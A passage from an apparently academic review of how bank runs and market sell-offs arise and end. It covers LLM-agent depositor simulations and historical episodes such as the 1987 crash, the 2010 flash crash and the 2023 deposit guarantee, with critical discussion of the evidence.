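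*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a related effect in a game about war. In each period, agents either attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Adding a third agent raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because each additional agent is another potential attacker.

Telling the agents when the game would end led to war in every game observed. Standard theory predicts this, because cooperation unravels backwards from the last period. The result probably doesn't apply to bank runs, because staying is still the best choice in the last round if the others stay.

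### Contagion through social media

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) let depositors influence each other through social media as well as through the bank's accounts. They simulate three banks with 50 depositors each. Two are modelled on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, which failed in 2023, and the third on a regional bank that survived. They base the social network partly on Twitter data from March 2023.

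In each of 50 rounds, a depositor sees the bank's balance sheet, an index of the bank's default risk, the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round, and posts from its neighbours in the network. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, then decides whether the depositor withdraws and can write a post. Withdrawals raise the risk index. If half the depositors withdraw in a round, for example, the index rises by 7 percentage points.

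In the main run with language models, Silicon Valley Bank failed after withdrawals of 30%, First Republic failed after 40%, and the regional bank survived with 6%. This matches the real order of events, but Rajan and Ruaño built much of that order into the simulation. They scripted Silicon Valley Bank's decline, had it fail at a lower level of withdrawals than the others, and reduced the spread of bad news to the regional bank by 80%. The main figures come from a single run.

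Rajan and Ruaño studied contagion in 4,900 simulations with different settings. They varied three channels: links between the two banks' depositors, the density of the network within each bank, and a general spillover of bad news. First Republic failed in 20% of simulations with only the links between banks, and in 5% with either of the other channels alone. It failed in 65% with links and a network together, and in 85% with all three channels. Each percentage comes from 20 simulations, so the rise from 65% to 85% is only four more failures, which is less convincing than the combined effect of links and a network.

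Rajan and Ruaño also report that First Republic usually survives when the spillover rate is below a tipping point of about 0.10. But in their main configuration, it failed in 65% of runs even with no spillover.

It's unclear whether language models made the decisions in those 4,900 simulation runs, which Rajan and Ruaño list separately from their "full LLM simulations". With 150 depositors and 50 rounds each, the runs could have required up to 37 million decisions. Rajan and Ruaño found the same pattern when they replaced the language model with a simple formula, and they attribute it to the structure of the simulation. The results are therefore evidence more about networks than about AI depositors.

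When language models did make the decisions, part of the contagion came from the prompt. It lists worried neighbours and heavy withdrawals in the previous round as reasons why the depositor is more likely to withdraw, so an agent that simply follows it will spread a panic. However, Rajan and Ruaño also checked the model against a laboratory experiment with human subjects, using a prompt that left out the experiment's results. Like the human subjects, the model became more cautious as banks became more vulnerable, but its choices varied less.

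The paper's comparison with global-games theory contains an error. Under the rule it uses, depositors withdraw if their signal of the bank's strength is below 0.25. The paper puts Silicon Valley Bank's strength at 0.93 with small signal errors, so almost nobody should withdraw, yet it reports a predicted withdrawal rate above 99%. This undermines its claim that the language models matched events better than the theory did.

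### Insurance, support and reassurance

Rajan and Ruaño's simulation is also one of the few in which language models know whether their deposits are insured. They report withdrawal rates of 81.3% for uninsured depositors and 34.5% for insured ones. It makes sense that uninsured depositors withdraw more, but the rates don't fit the bank totals. Any mix of the two groups would have a withdrawal rate of at least 34.5%, yet the three equally large banks averaged only about 25%. The group figures may include attempted withdrawals that the banks never processed.

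The comparison also mixes the effect of insurance with differences between banks, because 93% of depositors at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured and its decline was scripted. The prompt for uninsured depositors added a warning, marked as important, that they would probably lose most or all of their money if the bank failed. A cleaner test would vary only whether depositors at the same bank are insured.

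At a fixed round in the simulation, First Republic gets more cash and its risk index falls. This support represents the $30 billion that other banks deposited there in 2023. Rajan and Ruaño don't report a comparison without it, so its effect is unknown.

Kazinnik (2024), in *Bank Run, Interrupted*, looks at official reassurance more directly. Language models play people of different ages, incomes and levels of education, all with some uninsured deposits. They see a viral post urging everyone to withdraw, and say whether they would take out their money (the online appendix gives the wording). After the post, some receive an email or text message from their bank, others see a headline in which the President or the chairman of the Federal Reserve calls the banking system stable, and a comparison group sees a headline about the weather. Kazinnik also put the questions to 1,200 Americans in March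 2025 and used their answers to correct those of the language model, Google's Gemma.

According to the journal version of *Bank Run, Interrupted*, direct, personal messages from the bank substantially reduced the intention to withdraw when they combined strong reassurance with "explicit survival clauses". Kazinnik then used the estimated effects in a separate model of contagion among depositors.

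These results show the effect of statements alone, since neither the Federal Reserve nor the President offers a loan or a guarantee. They also come from language models imitating people. Gemma's explanations include being frightened by the post or being close to retirement, which would not be reasons for a program that manages a company's cash. Such a program might ignore a reassuring headline, or give it more weight if its instructions told it to trust official sources.

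None of these experiments tests an authority that adapts. Kazinnik's messages are fixed, Rajan and Ruaño's support arrives on schedule, and FRAIL has no authority. The closest case is FRAIL's bank when it offers payments or seeks agreements, because it can change its approach after seeing what depositors do. But it has no outside money, and its survival is at stake.

Adding an authority to FRAIL would be fairly simple. The bank becomes insolvent only because it sells assets at 0.85. If a central bank lent it cash against those assets at less than 11.4% interest over the whole game, withdrawals would no longer make it insolvent, because each withdrawal would cost the bank less than the 1.114 it had promised. Researchers could compare a loan guaranteed from the start with one the central bank decides on in each round, and see whether depositors still run before they know its decision.

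## Records of automated markets under stress

Records of real markets show prices and trades but usually little about why anyone sold, whereas researchers running a simulation know the payoffs and what each agent saw. Programs reacted to one another's trades in the stock market crash of 1987, the losses of quantitative funds in 2007 and the flash crash of 2010. In all three, fixed rules could explain much of the selling, without any expectations about what other traders would do.

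### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a formula that limited an investor's losses by selling more shares the further prices fell. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the 1987 crash, found that a typical formula called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. Such formulas covered $60–90 billion of shares, about 2% of the US stock market on the Task Force's figures.

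The insurers sold mainly stock index futures, contracts traded in Chicago whose value follows a share index. When futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, index arbitrage programs bought the futures and sold the shares in New York. This spread the selling pressure from Chicago to New York.

The fall began with news of a large trade deficit and a proposed tax law that hurt the shares of takeover targets. By the close on Friday 16 October, the market was down about 10% and the formulas required sales of at least $12 billion. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion, because people still had to carry out the sales and had fallen behind.

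On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6%, to 1,738. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2:00 p.m., portfolio insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow dropped from 2,140 to 1,950. Over the day they sold $4 billion of futures, more than 40% of futures volume, excluding trades by market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell).

Such formulas amplify a fall in prices even if traders have no beliefs about each other. With $60 billion insured, each 1% drop in prices requires another $1.2 billion of sales. If, for illustration, selling $1 billion lowered prices by 0.5%, a 1% drop would cause a further 0.6% drop, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If it lowered prices by more than about 0.83%, each round of sales would be larger than the last.

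The Task Force describes hedge funds, investment banks and other institutions that understood the insurers' formulas, could see that the insurers had sold less than the formulas required, and sold first in the hope of buying back at lower prices. The more they expected the insurers to sell, the more attractive it was to sell early. This differs from a run in which everyone could have safely stayed in the market, because the insurers' sales were coming anyway. A trader who predicted them would have had reason to sell even if no other trader did.

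The Task Force's trading data complicate this account. On Monday, the worst day of the crash, the large trading-oriented institutions in its sample sold $1.75 billion of shares and bought $1.32 billion. In futures, they sold $2.59 billion and bought $4.51 billion. Across both markets, they bought about $1.5 billion more than they sold. They may have sold early and bought back later, but the daily totals don't show the order of the trades.

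*Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) explains how a fairly small amount of hedging could cause a crash. Investors in its model use prices to judge what others know. If they can't tell whether a fall comes from hedging formulas or from sellers with bad news, they are less willing to buy. Prices then have to fall further to attract buyers, which makes the formulas sell more. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* reports a result from the model: portfolio insurance covering 5% of the market can set off a 30% fall if other investors are completely unaware of it. In 1987 the insured share was less than half of that and many professionals knew about the selling, so the example doesn't describe that year's crash.

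The same article quotes Merton Miller's view that announcing the insurers' sales in advance might have brought in buyers sooner. The Task Force's account suggests a risk, since traders who foresaw the sales tried to sell first. An investor who can hold shares for years has reason to buy when the seller isn't acting on bad news, while a trader who plans to hold them for only hours has reason to sell before the announced sales. The effect of an announcement would depend on how much money each kind of investor had available.

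Danielsson and Uthemann liken AI systems that rely on common data to portfolio insurance, but the comparison is only partly right. In their model, shared information coordinates agents because they know that the others have it too, whereas Gennotte and Leland find that the danger is greatest when other investors don't know about the portfolio insurers' formulas.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, test whether the quantities sold can explain the price falls in several crashes. They find that the 1987 fall was about the size their theory of trading costs predicts, so the amount sold can explain the price without any extra panic. But this takes the sales as given, and many of them were a response to falling prices.

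### How the 1987 crash ended

Before trading opened on Tuesday 20 October, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash. The Dow rose by almost 200 points in the first hour, but S&P 500 futures fell 27% between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. The New York Stock Exchange had barred securities firms from using its automated order system for index arbitrage on their own account. This reduced selling of shares through that system, but it also removed programs that would normally have bought the cheap futures.

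The Chicago exchange then suspended futures trading until 1:05 p.m. The Dow gained 125 points in the first 45 minutes, but lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. The halt had kept most of the insurers out of the market only temporarily, and they still had shares to sell.

A more lasting recovery began around 2:00 p.m., as large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. The Dow rose 170 points by 3:30 and ended the day 102 points up. By that evening, companies had announced more than $6 billion in buybacks. The Task Force attributes the recovery to these announcements and to investors' expectation of further buybacks. Investors could therefore push prices up before the companies had spent all the money, much as depositors in the models respond to expected support.

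### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer model suffered some of the largest losses in their history. They held some shares and sold others short (borrowed and sold them) so that general market movements would largely cancel out. Because the funds did not disclose their trades, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of this kind. Each day the strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better.

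| Date in August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52% in 2006, so its losses from Tuesday to Thursday were extraordinary. Yet the overall market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the strategy lost only 0.43% over the full week.

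Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to meet a lender's demand for cash. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings. As those funds lost money, they reduced their positions, which caused more losses and more selling. This could happen without the funds communicating or anticipating each other's trades, because their holdings were similar.

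Borrowing magnified the losses of funds that waited. According to Khandani and Lo, total positions of 4 to 10 times a fund's capital were common for such strategies. At 8 times, the simulated three-day loss would have been about 27% of the starting capital. A fund that kept its full position would have regained about 24 percentage points on Friday, compared with about 12 for one that had halved its position. The funds would probably have done better if they had all held on instead of selling, so this would count as a coordination failure if their lenders would have let them hold on.

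Khandani and Lo (2008), in a follow-up with the same title, used records of individual trades to date the selling. They infer a brief wave from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one from the opening until about 1:00 p.m. on 6 August. They also ranked shares on five measures that such funds commonly use. In early August, whether a share ranked near the top or bottom explained more than 10% of the variation in trading activity across shares, compared with less than 5% at all times before July. This is good evidence that portfolios built on similar measures were being traded, although it doesn't identify the owners.

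Khandani and Lo also simulated a fast version of the strategy, which traded every five minutes and profited when small price moves reversed. It lost money on 6 and 7 August, then far more on the 8th. They conjecture that high-frequency hedge funds acting as market makers stopped trading on the 8th because of the earlier losses. Unlike official market makers, these funds had no duty to keep trading. If so, each withdrawal may have made withdrawing more attractive to the remaining funds, which would have faced even more selling.

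The evidence for this withdrawal is weaker than the evidence for the selling. One of its two main signs, a jump in how far each trade moved prices, came on 10 August, two days after the supposed withdrawal. Market conditions had also already worsened in July. Khandani and Lo estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved prices as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July, but this comparison depends heavily on their assumption that price changes rise with the logarithm of trade size.

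The cause of Friday's reversal is also unclear. Khandani and Lo suggest that new investors bought the underpriced shares, that the forced selling had finished, or both. They call all their conclusions speculative, and cannot tell whether a lender forced the first sales or several managers independently chose to reduce risk. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even those directly involved might not have known how their own trades fitted into the wider events. Managers who didn't realise that others were selling the same shares could not have sold because they expected those others to keep selling, though they might have started to do so once they saw the effect on prices.

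### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about Greek debt had pushed US share indices down by more than 4%. The indices then fell another 5–6% within minutes before rebounding, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, described the sales as genuine hedging, or protection against losses elsewhere. The selling program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. Drum (2010), citing the official report, notes that the program took no account of price or time.

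High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that shortly before the low, they traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trading raised the volume but absorbed little of the selling. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) describes the resulting feedback, in which the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster.

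The strength of this feedback depends on how often each contract changed hands. If a contract changed hands five times in a minute, including the original sale, it would add five to the volume and lead the program to sell 0.45 more contracts in the next minute. Over many minutes, each extra contract sold would lead to about 1.8 sales by the program in total, including the first. If contracts changed hands more than 11 times a minute, the program's sales would keep growing on their own.

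Between 2:32 and 2:45, the fund sold about 35,000 contracts, while fundamental sellers as a whole (the report's term for investors selling to reduce their positions) sold a net 80,000. Investors on the other side bought about 50,000, so traders who didn't want to hold the contracts for long had to absorb much of the difference. Some of these traders had good reason to stop buying once they expected others to stop, because they would have had nobody to resell to. The trading records don't show whether they stopped for that reason or because they had reached fixed limits on risk.

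### The five-second halt

At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause was meant to prevent a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price reaches a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry them out (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The price was at its low for the day when the pause began. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and then rose.

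The fund's program kept selling until 2:51. If it completed the order by then, it sold about 40,000 contracts in the six minutes after the pause, compared with 35,000 in the 13 minutes before it, so it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. Since this forced selling continued during the recovery, buyers must have become more willing to buy, or other sellers less willing to sell.

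The pause may have helped prices recover by changing expectations, because traders could see new buyers arriving. It may instead have given buyers time to place orders, or stopped a chain of stop-loss sales. Prices may also have already been low enough to attract buyers without a pause. A rule that halts trading after extreme falls will often do so just before a rebound, even if the halt has no effect.

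The pause in one futures contract didn't end the wider disruption. The gap between buying and selling prices quickly narrowed, but staff at the futures regulator told a meeting covered by FIA, a futures industry association, that far fewer orders were still waiting in the market than before. At about the same time, a second shortage of buyers developed in individual shares.

Kyle and Obizhaeva find that two flash crashes, including this one, caused larger temporary price falls than expected from the quantities sold. They attribute the difference to fast selling. If they are right, the speed of the fund's program was part of the cause, but buyers who withdrew because they feared others' selling could produce the same excess fall.

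### Telling a run from forced selling

Bad news, selling by fixed rules and a self-fulfilling run can all produce a sudden fall in prices. What happens afterwards helps only a little:

| | Bad news | Fixed rules | Self-fulfilling run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do prices recover? | Not unless the news changes | Usually, once selling ends or buyers arrive | Usually, once expectations change |
| Who sells? | Investors who now value the asset less | Investors whose rule or lender requires it | Investors who expect others to sell |
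| Would they stay if they expected others to stay? | No | No, if the rule still applied | Yes |

After the 1987 crash, the Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000, recovering only about a fifth to a third of the 769 points it had lost since 13 October. This suggests that investors also came to value shares less, though the crash itself may have changed their view. The prices affected in 2007 recovered almost completely, which is evidence against bad news about the companies as the cause. Such a recovery could follow either forced selling or a run.

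Answering the last question in the table requires three kinds of data. Complete records of orders, including cancelled ones, would show who moved first and which buyers withdrew. Records of positions and loans would show which sellers had to sell because of a rule or a lender. Researchers would also need evidence of what the other sellers expected at the time. Robert Shiller surveyed investors about the 1987 crash (the study is listed in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*). However, people questioned after a crash may misremember what they believed during it.

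Programs could provide better evidence than people about why they sold. If a firm has kept the program and its inputs, an investigator can run it again with the same prices and losses but with a forecast that others will stay in the market. If it still sells, its own rule or losses explain the sale. If it stays, its original sale depended on expecting a run. This wouldn't work as well for a program that bases its forecast entirely on falling prices, because the investigator couldn't change the forecast without changing the prices. Investigators would also need many firms' programs to establish that the whole group could have stayed.

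Researchers could also test the effect of trading halts by comparing price falls just large enough to trigger a halt with falls just short of it. If prices recovered faster after the halts, that would be better evidence of an effect than a single rebound at 2:45 p.m. But if traders knew the trigger and sold before the market reached it, the rule would already have affected both groups.

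## Records of how people and programs reacted to expected intervention

When traders know that an authority may step in, they can react before it does. In the euro area in 2012 and the United States in 2020 and 2023, a sell-off or a run ended soon after authorities promised support. In US money-market funds in March 2020 and on China's stock exchanges in January 2016, people seem to have withdrawn money or sold shares sooner because they might soon be unable to. Most of these agents were people, some of them using programs.

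### The European Central Bank's promise of 2012

In the summer of 2012, investors demanded high interest rates to lend to Italy and Spain, arguably higher than the two countries' finances justified. On 26 July, Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" within its mandate to preserve the euro. On 2 August he said it might buy government bonds. On 6 September the ECB published the terms of a bond-buying programme called Outright Monetary Transactions. Purchases would have no limit set in advance, would focus on bonds with up to three years left to run, and would be subject to conditions. Two years later, no country had asked the ECB to activate the programme.

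Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, compared changes in bond yields (the annual return buyers demand) on each announcement day and the day after with changes on other days between 2007 and early 2013. They also controlled for surprises in 151 kinds of economic data release. Over the six days, two-year yields fell by 1.75 percentage points in Italy and 2.09 in Spain, while German and French two-year yields moved by less than 0.1. When they counted five days per announcement instead of two, the falls were 1.72 and 2.78 points, so there was no quick reversal. About half of the six-day fall came on the day of the London speech and the day after, before the programme existed.

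The comparison with Germany and France rules out news that moved all euro-area yields alike, but not news about the weaker countries alone, such as political statements, which the 151 data releases don't cover. Yields on ten-year bonds, which the ECB didn't plan to buy, fell less than half as much as yields on two-year bonds. This fits the terms of the programme, but relief from fear of a default or a break-up of the euro within months would produce the same pattern, because investors with that fear would demand the most extra yield on short-term bonds.

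The fall in yields also doesn't show that a self-fulfilling panic had caused the high yields. Yields may have fallen because investors thought default less likely, worried less that Italy would leave the euro and repay them in a weaker currency, or expected a large buyer to push prices up. *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, by Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, separates such explanations using the prices of the same governments' bonds in euros and in dollars, along with corporate bonds and default insurance. A dollar bond carries the risk of default but not of repayment in lira.

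### Corporate bonds in March 2020

In early March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, US corporate bonds fell sharply, even those of companies that were very unlikely to default. Haddad, Moreira and Muir, in *When Selling Becomes Viral*, give the example of Google, which held more cash than it owed. One of its bonds went from yielding about 0.25 percentage points more than a safe bond to about 1.5 points more, while the price of insurance against a Google default barely changed. Investment-grade bonds (those with safer credit ratings) lost about 20% overall, but would have lost about 6% if they had moved in line with default insurance. According to the paper, the best explanation is that certain investors, such as mutual funds, urgently needed cash and sold large positions.

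On 23 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy investment-grade corporate bonds for the first time. Prices rose by about 7% that day, which added roughly $500 billion to the market's value. The Fed had bought almost none by early June and eventually bought about $15 billion. If those purchases alone explained the rise, each dollar the Fed spent would have had to raise the market's value by about $33. Estimates for other bond and stock purchases range from about $0.30 to $5 per dollar spent.

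Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2023), in *Whatever It Takes?*, used options to work out what investors expected the Fed to do. A put option pays out if a price falls below an agreed level, so a put set far below today's price has value only if investors think a crash is possible. From options at many levels, the researchers derived the probabilities that investors attached to bond prices three months ahead, before and after the announcement. These probabilities include an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk. The researchers then matched the two distributions percentile by percentile. If the 10th percentile rose from 70 to 94.5, for example, they would infer that investors expected the Fed to raise prices by 35% in that outcome.

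Investors expected the Fed to support bond prices much more in bad outcomes than in good ones. If prices would otherwise have fallen by 30%, they expected the Fed to raise them by about 35% from that lower level, leaving a loss of 5.5%. If prices would have risen by 10% anyway, they expected it to add about 1%. Haddad and colleagues calculated how far prices would have jumped if investors had expected no more support in bad outcomes than when prices would otherwise have stayed unchanged. The extra support expected in bad outcomes accounts for 53% of the actual jump.

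This method assumes that the announcement didn't change how investors priced risk over those three months. When Haddad and colleagues allowed for such a change, the estimated support shrank by about a third but remained just as lopsided.

The option prices fit two explanations and don't settle which is right. Investors may have expected the Fed to buy far more bonds in a crash, about $500 billion under one of the paper's assumptions. Or they may have expected no crash, because nobody would rush to sell if the Fed was ready to buy. The announcement ended a coordination failure only if the second explanation is right.

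Researchers also disagree about whether the announcement worked because the Fed promised to buy particular bonds. High-yield bonds (those with riskier ratings), stocks and US government bonds barely moved on 23 March, according to *When Selling Becomes Viral*. High-yield bonds rose strongly on 9 April, when the Fed extended the programme to some of them. This suggests investors were responding to support for particular bonds rather than to general relief.

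Gilchrist, Wei and colleagues, in *The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk*, made a closer comparison. The Fed would buy only bonds with five years or less to run, so they compared bonds of the same companies on either side of that limit. The extra yield fell further on eligible bonds than on ineligible ones. But investors had sold short-term bonds first in the panic, so the extra yield on those bonds had risen most and had further to fall. After allowing for this, Gilchrist and colleagues found no gap at the five-year limit and concluded that the announcement worked mainly by making investors less averse to risk. Six to eight hours after an actual purchase, the bond's extra yield was only 0.03 percentage points lower relative to ineligible bonds.

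By contrast, Boyarchenko, Kovner and Shachar's *It's what you say and what you buy* (2022) finds a different effect on eligible bonds and a significant effect of direct purchases. Their working paper attributes only a third of the improvement in prices and trading conditions to the announcement date, with more coming as the Fed gave details and began to buy. The Fed also announced other measures on 23 March, including an expansion of its existing bond purchases. It is therefore uncertain how much of the recovery the promise alone produced, although all these studies find a substantial effect before the Fed bought any corporate bonds.

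A promise did much less for US government bonds in the same month. Vissing-Jorgensen (2020) found that the Fed's announcement of purchases on 15 March did not stop yields from rising, but its very large purchases did. The Fed bought more than $1 trillion of these bonds within three weeks. Haddad and colleagues suggest that investors already expected such purchases, because the Fed had made them in earlier crises, so they learned little from the announcement. Sellers may also have needed cash immediately, which the announcement didn't provide, and so would have sold even if they were sure that prices would recover the next month.

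### The deposit guarantee of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, after many of its uninsured depositors tried to withdraw their money. On Sunday the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that they would protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, including those with deposits above the insurance limit (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement on Actions*, 2023). The Fed also offered new loans to other banks to help them meet withdrawals, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

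*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses payments between banks to follow deposits day by day, measuring how unusual each bank's net outflow was for that bank. It identifies 22 banks that suffered a run, far more than the two that failed. Liberty Street Economics reports from the same research that highly unusual outflows occurred on only two days, Friday 10 March and Monday 13 March. The guarantee therefore came before the second day of the run, and the run stopped on Tuesday.

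Depositors who withdrew money on Monday may have doubted the guarantee, or they may have already decided to withdraw when it was announced and been waiting for the payment system to open. The guarantee formally covered only the two failed banks, so depositors at other banks had to infer that the authorities would do the same for them.

The timing is suggestive, but no similar group of banks went without the support for comparison. The new Fed loans began at the same time. Cipriani and colleagues find that a fairly small number of large depositors drove the runs, so outflows could also have stopped because those depositors had already left. The surviving banks borrowed from the Fed and the Federal Home Loan Banks (government-sponsored lenders) to replace lost deposits, and raised their deposit rates. Any of these could have helped even if nobody had changed their mind about the safety of deposits.

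There is better evidence that coordination played a part in the runs themselves. Many banks with similarly weak finances had no run, and the banks that had runs were disproportionately likely to be publicly traded. A falling share price is a public signal that can coordinate large depositors. Publicly traded banks may also differ from other banks in other ways, such as having more corporate depositors who watch the news.

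The support did not restore confidence in every bank. On 16 March, four days after the guarantee, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Statement by the Department of the Treasury, Federal Reserve, FDIC* (2023). The authorities said the deposits showed the banking system's resilience, but First Republic failed later that spring.

### Money-market funds and the 30% line

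A prime money-market fund lends to companies and banks for short periods, and its investors treat their shares almost like cash. After investors ran on such funds in 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required them to hold at least 30% of their assets in forms they could turn into cash within a week. From October 2016, funds that fell below 30% could also charge a fee on withdrawals or stop them temporarily with a gate (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*). Each fund published its percentage every business day, so investors could see how close it was to being allowed to impose a gate.

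When a fund pays withdrawals out of its liquid assets, it moves closer to the 30% line. A fund with 40% in liquid assets reaches the line after paying out about 14% of its total assets, and a fund with 35% reaches it after paying out about 7%. Each investor who leaves therefore gives the others more reason to leave, as the theory of preemptive runs predicts.

In March 2020, investors left faster as their fund came closer to 30%. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the possibility of gates and fees made the run worse. An August 2020 draft, *Runs and Interventions in the Time of Covid-19* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), said only that it might have.

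Investors might have left low-liquidity funds first even without the rule, because such funds would soon have to sell assets at a loss. According to Crane Data, the researchers checked this by comparing 2020 with the runs of 2008 and 2011, when funds had no such rule. If low liquidity alone drove investors out, it should have done so in those years too.

This comparison helps, but other things had changed besides the rule on gates. The same 2016 reform made the share price of institutional prime funds move with the value of their assets instead of staying fixed at a dollar. That should have weakened the incentive to leave first, since investors leaving a fund whose assets had lost value no longer got a full dollar per share. But it may also have changed who invested in these funds. The pandemic, which made many companies want cash at once, was also a different shock from a banking crisis.

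The same investors soon faced the opposite kind of intervention. On 20 March the Fed set up a facility that lent to banks against high-quality assets the banks bought from the funds, so the funds could raise cash without selling into a frozen market. Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) estimate that it lent about $58 billion in total. According to *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility*, outflows then fell more at funds with a larger share of illiquid assets, which had the most to gain from the facility. Interest rates also fell faster on securities the facility accepted than on those it didn't, even after allowing for credit risk.

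This is the closest comparison available between the two kinds of intervention, because the funds, the investors and the month were the same. Withdrawals were faster when a gate was in prospect and slower when a source of cash was actually available. The comparison is imperfect because the funds with the heaviest withdrawals also had the most room for them to slow, and the Fed's other programmes began in the same weeks.

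In July 2023 the SEC removed the gates from its rule, along with the link between the 30% level and fees, so funds no longer have a published liquidity level below which they may suspend withdrawals. On days when withdrawals are unusually large, institutional prime funds must now charge a fee to the investors who withdraw, unless the cost to the fund is negligible. Some incentive to leave early remains, because an investor who expects a rush tomorrow can avoid the fee by withdrawing today.

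### China's trading halts of January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker, an automatic halt to share trading, at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. MIT Sloan recounts that the rule halted trading on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four days, and that the authorities abolished it almost at once. On both days, the index reached the 7% limit within minutes after the first halt ended.

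Traders seem to have rushed to sell while they still could. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

Two days are very little evidence, however, and the market might have fallen as far without the rule. Because the rule closes the market after a 7% fall, every closure it triggers will follow a large fall, whether or not the rule contributed to it. To show that the rule sped up the selling, researchers need to compare similar falls with and without a limit close by.

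*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how an approaching halt affects trading. Investors in the model trade to share risk and know they can't adjust their positions during a halt. Someone holding shares with borrowed money could suffer a large loss while unable to sell, and so has reason to cut the position beforehand. As the market nears the limit, trading increases, prices swing more, and large falls become more likely than large rises. Economists call this the magnet effect. The paper's empirical analysis supports these predictions.

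Larger price swings can trigger a trading halt even without bad news. Suppose the market is one percentage point above the limit and moves randomly, with a standard deviation of 1% per hour. The chance that it touches the limit within the hour is about 32%. If the standard deviation doubles to 2%, the chance rises to about 62%.

Markets are more volatile than usual after falling 4% in a day, with or without a circuit breaker. Higher volatility near the limit is therefore evidence of a magnet effect only if volatility rises more than it would after the same fall in a market where the limit is further away or doesn't exist.

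The model also doesn't imply that every halt is harmful. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) treats falling markets as possible coordination failures, much like bank runs, and halts as a way to contain them. It shows how an exchange could set the limits and identifies conditions in which the exchange should have no circuit breaker. In China, the gap of only two percentage points between the triggers for a short pause and a full closure may have been worse than the halt itself. The 2010 pause in US futures stopped trading for only five seconds, so few traders would have had reason to sell ahead of it.

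### What separates the two groups

The clearest difference is that expected support makes waiting safer, while an expected gate or halt makes waiting riskier for anyone who can still get out.

| Case | Expected action | For someone who waits | Visible numerical trigger? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 2012 | Bond purchases without a fixed limit | Less risk of loss | No | Yields fell with no purchases |
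| US corporate bonds, 2020 | Bond purchases, more if prices fell | Less risk of loss | No | Prices rose before purchases |
| US banks, 2023 | Guarantee at two banks, loans to others | Less risk of loss | No | Outflows stopped after one more business day |
| US prime funds, March 2020 | Gate or fee | Risk of being stuck or paying | Yes, 30% liquid assets | Faster withdrawals near the line |
| US prime funds, after 20 March | Cash against the funds' assets | Less risk of a gate or forced sales | No | Slower withdrawals |
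| China, 2016 | Trading halt | Risk of being stuck | Yes, falls of 5% and 7% | Market reached the second limit within minutes |

None of the support in the table had a numerical trigger, while both restrictions on exit did. These cases therefore can't show whether a visible trigger is harmful in itself or only when it restricts exit. They also aren't direct evidence for the facilities that Danielsson and Uthemann propose, which would combine support with a published trigger.

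Ordinary deposit insurance comes closer to such a facility, because the insurer commits to the payment in advance and a bank's failure triggers it. In March 2023, depositors withdrew mainly large, uninsured deposits. This fits the idea that automatic support discourages people from leaving, though insured depositors are often households that rarely move their money for any reason.

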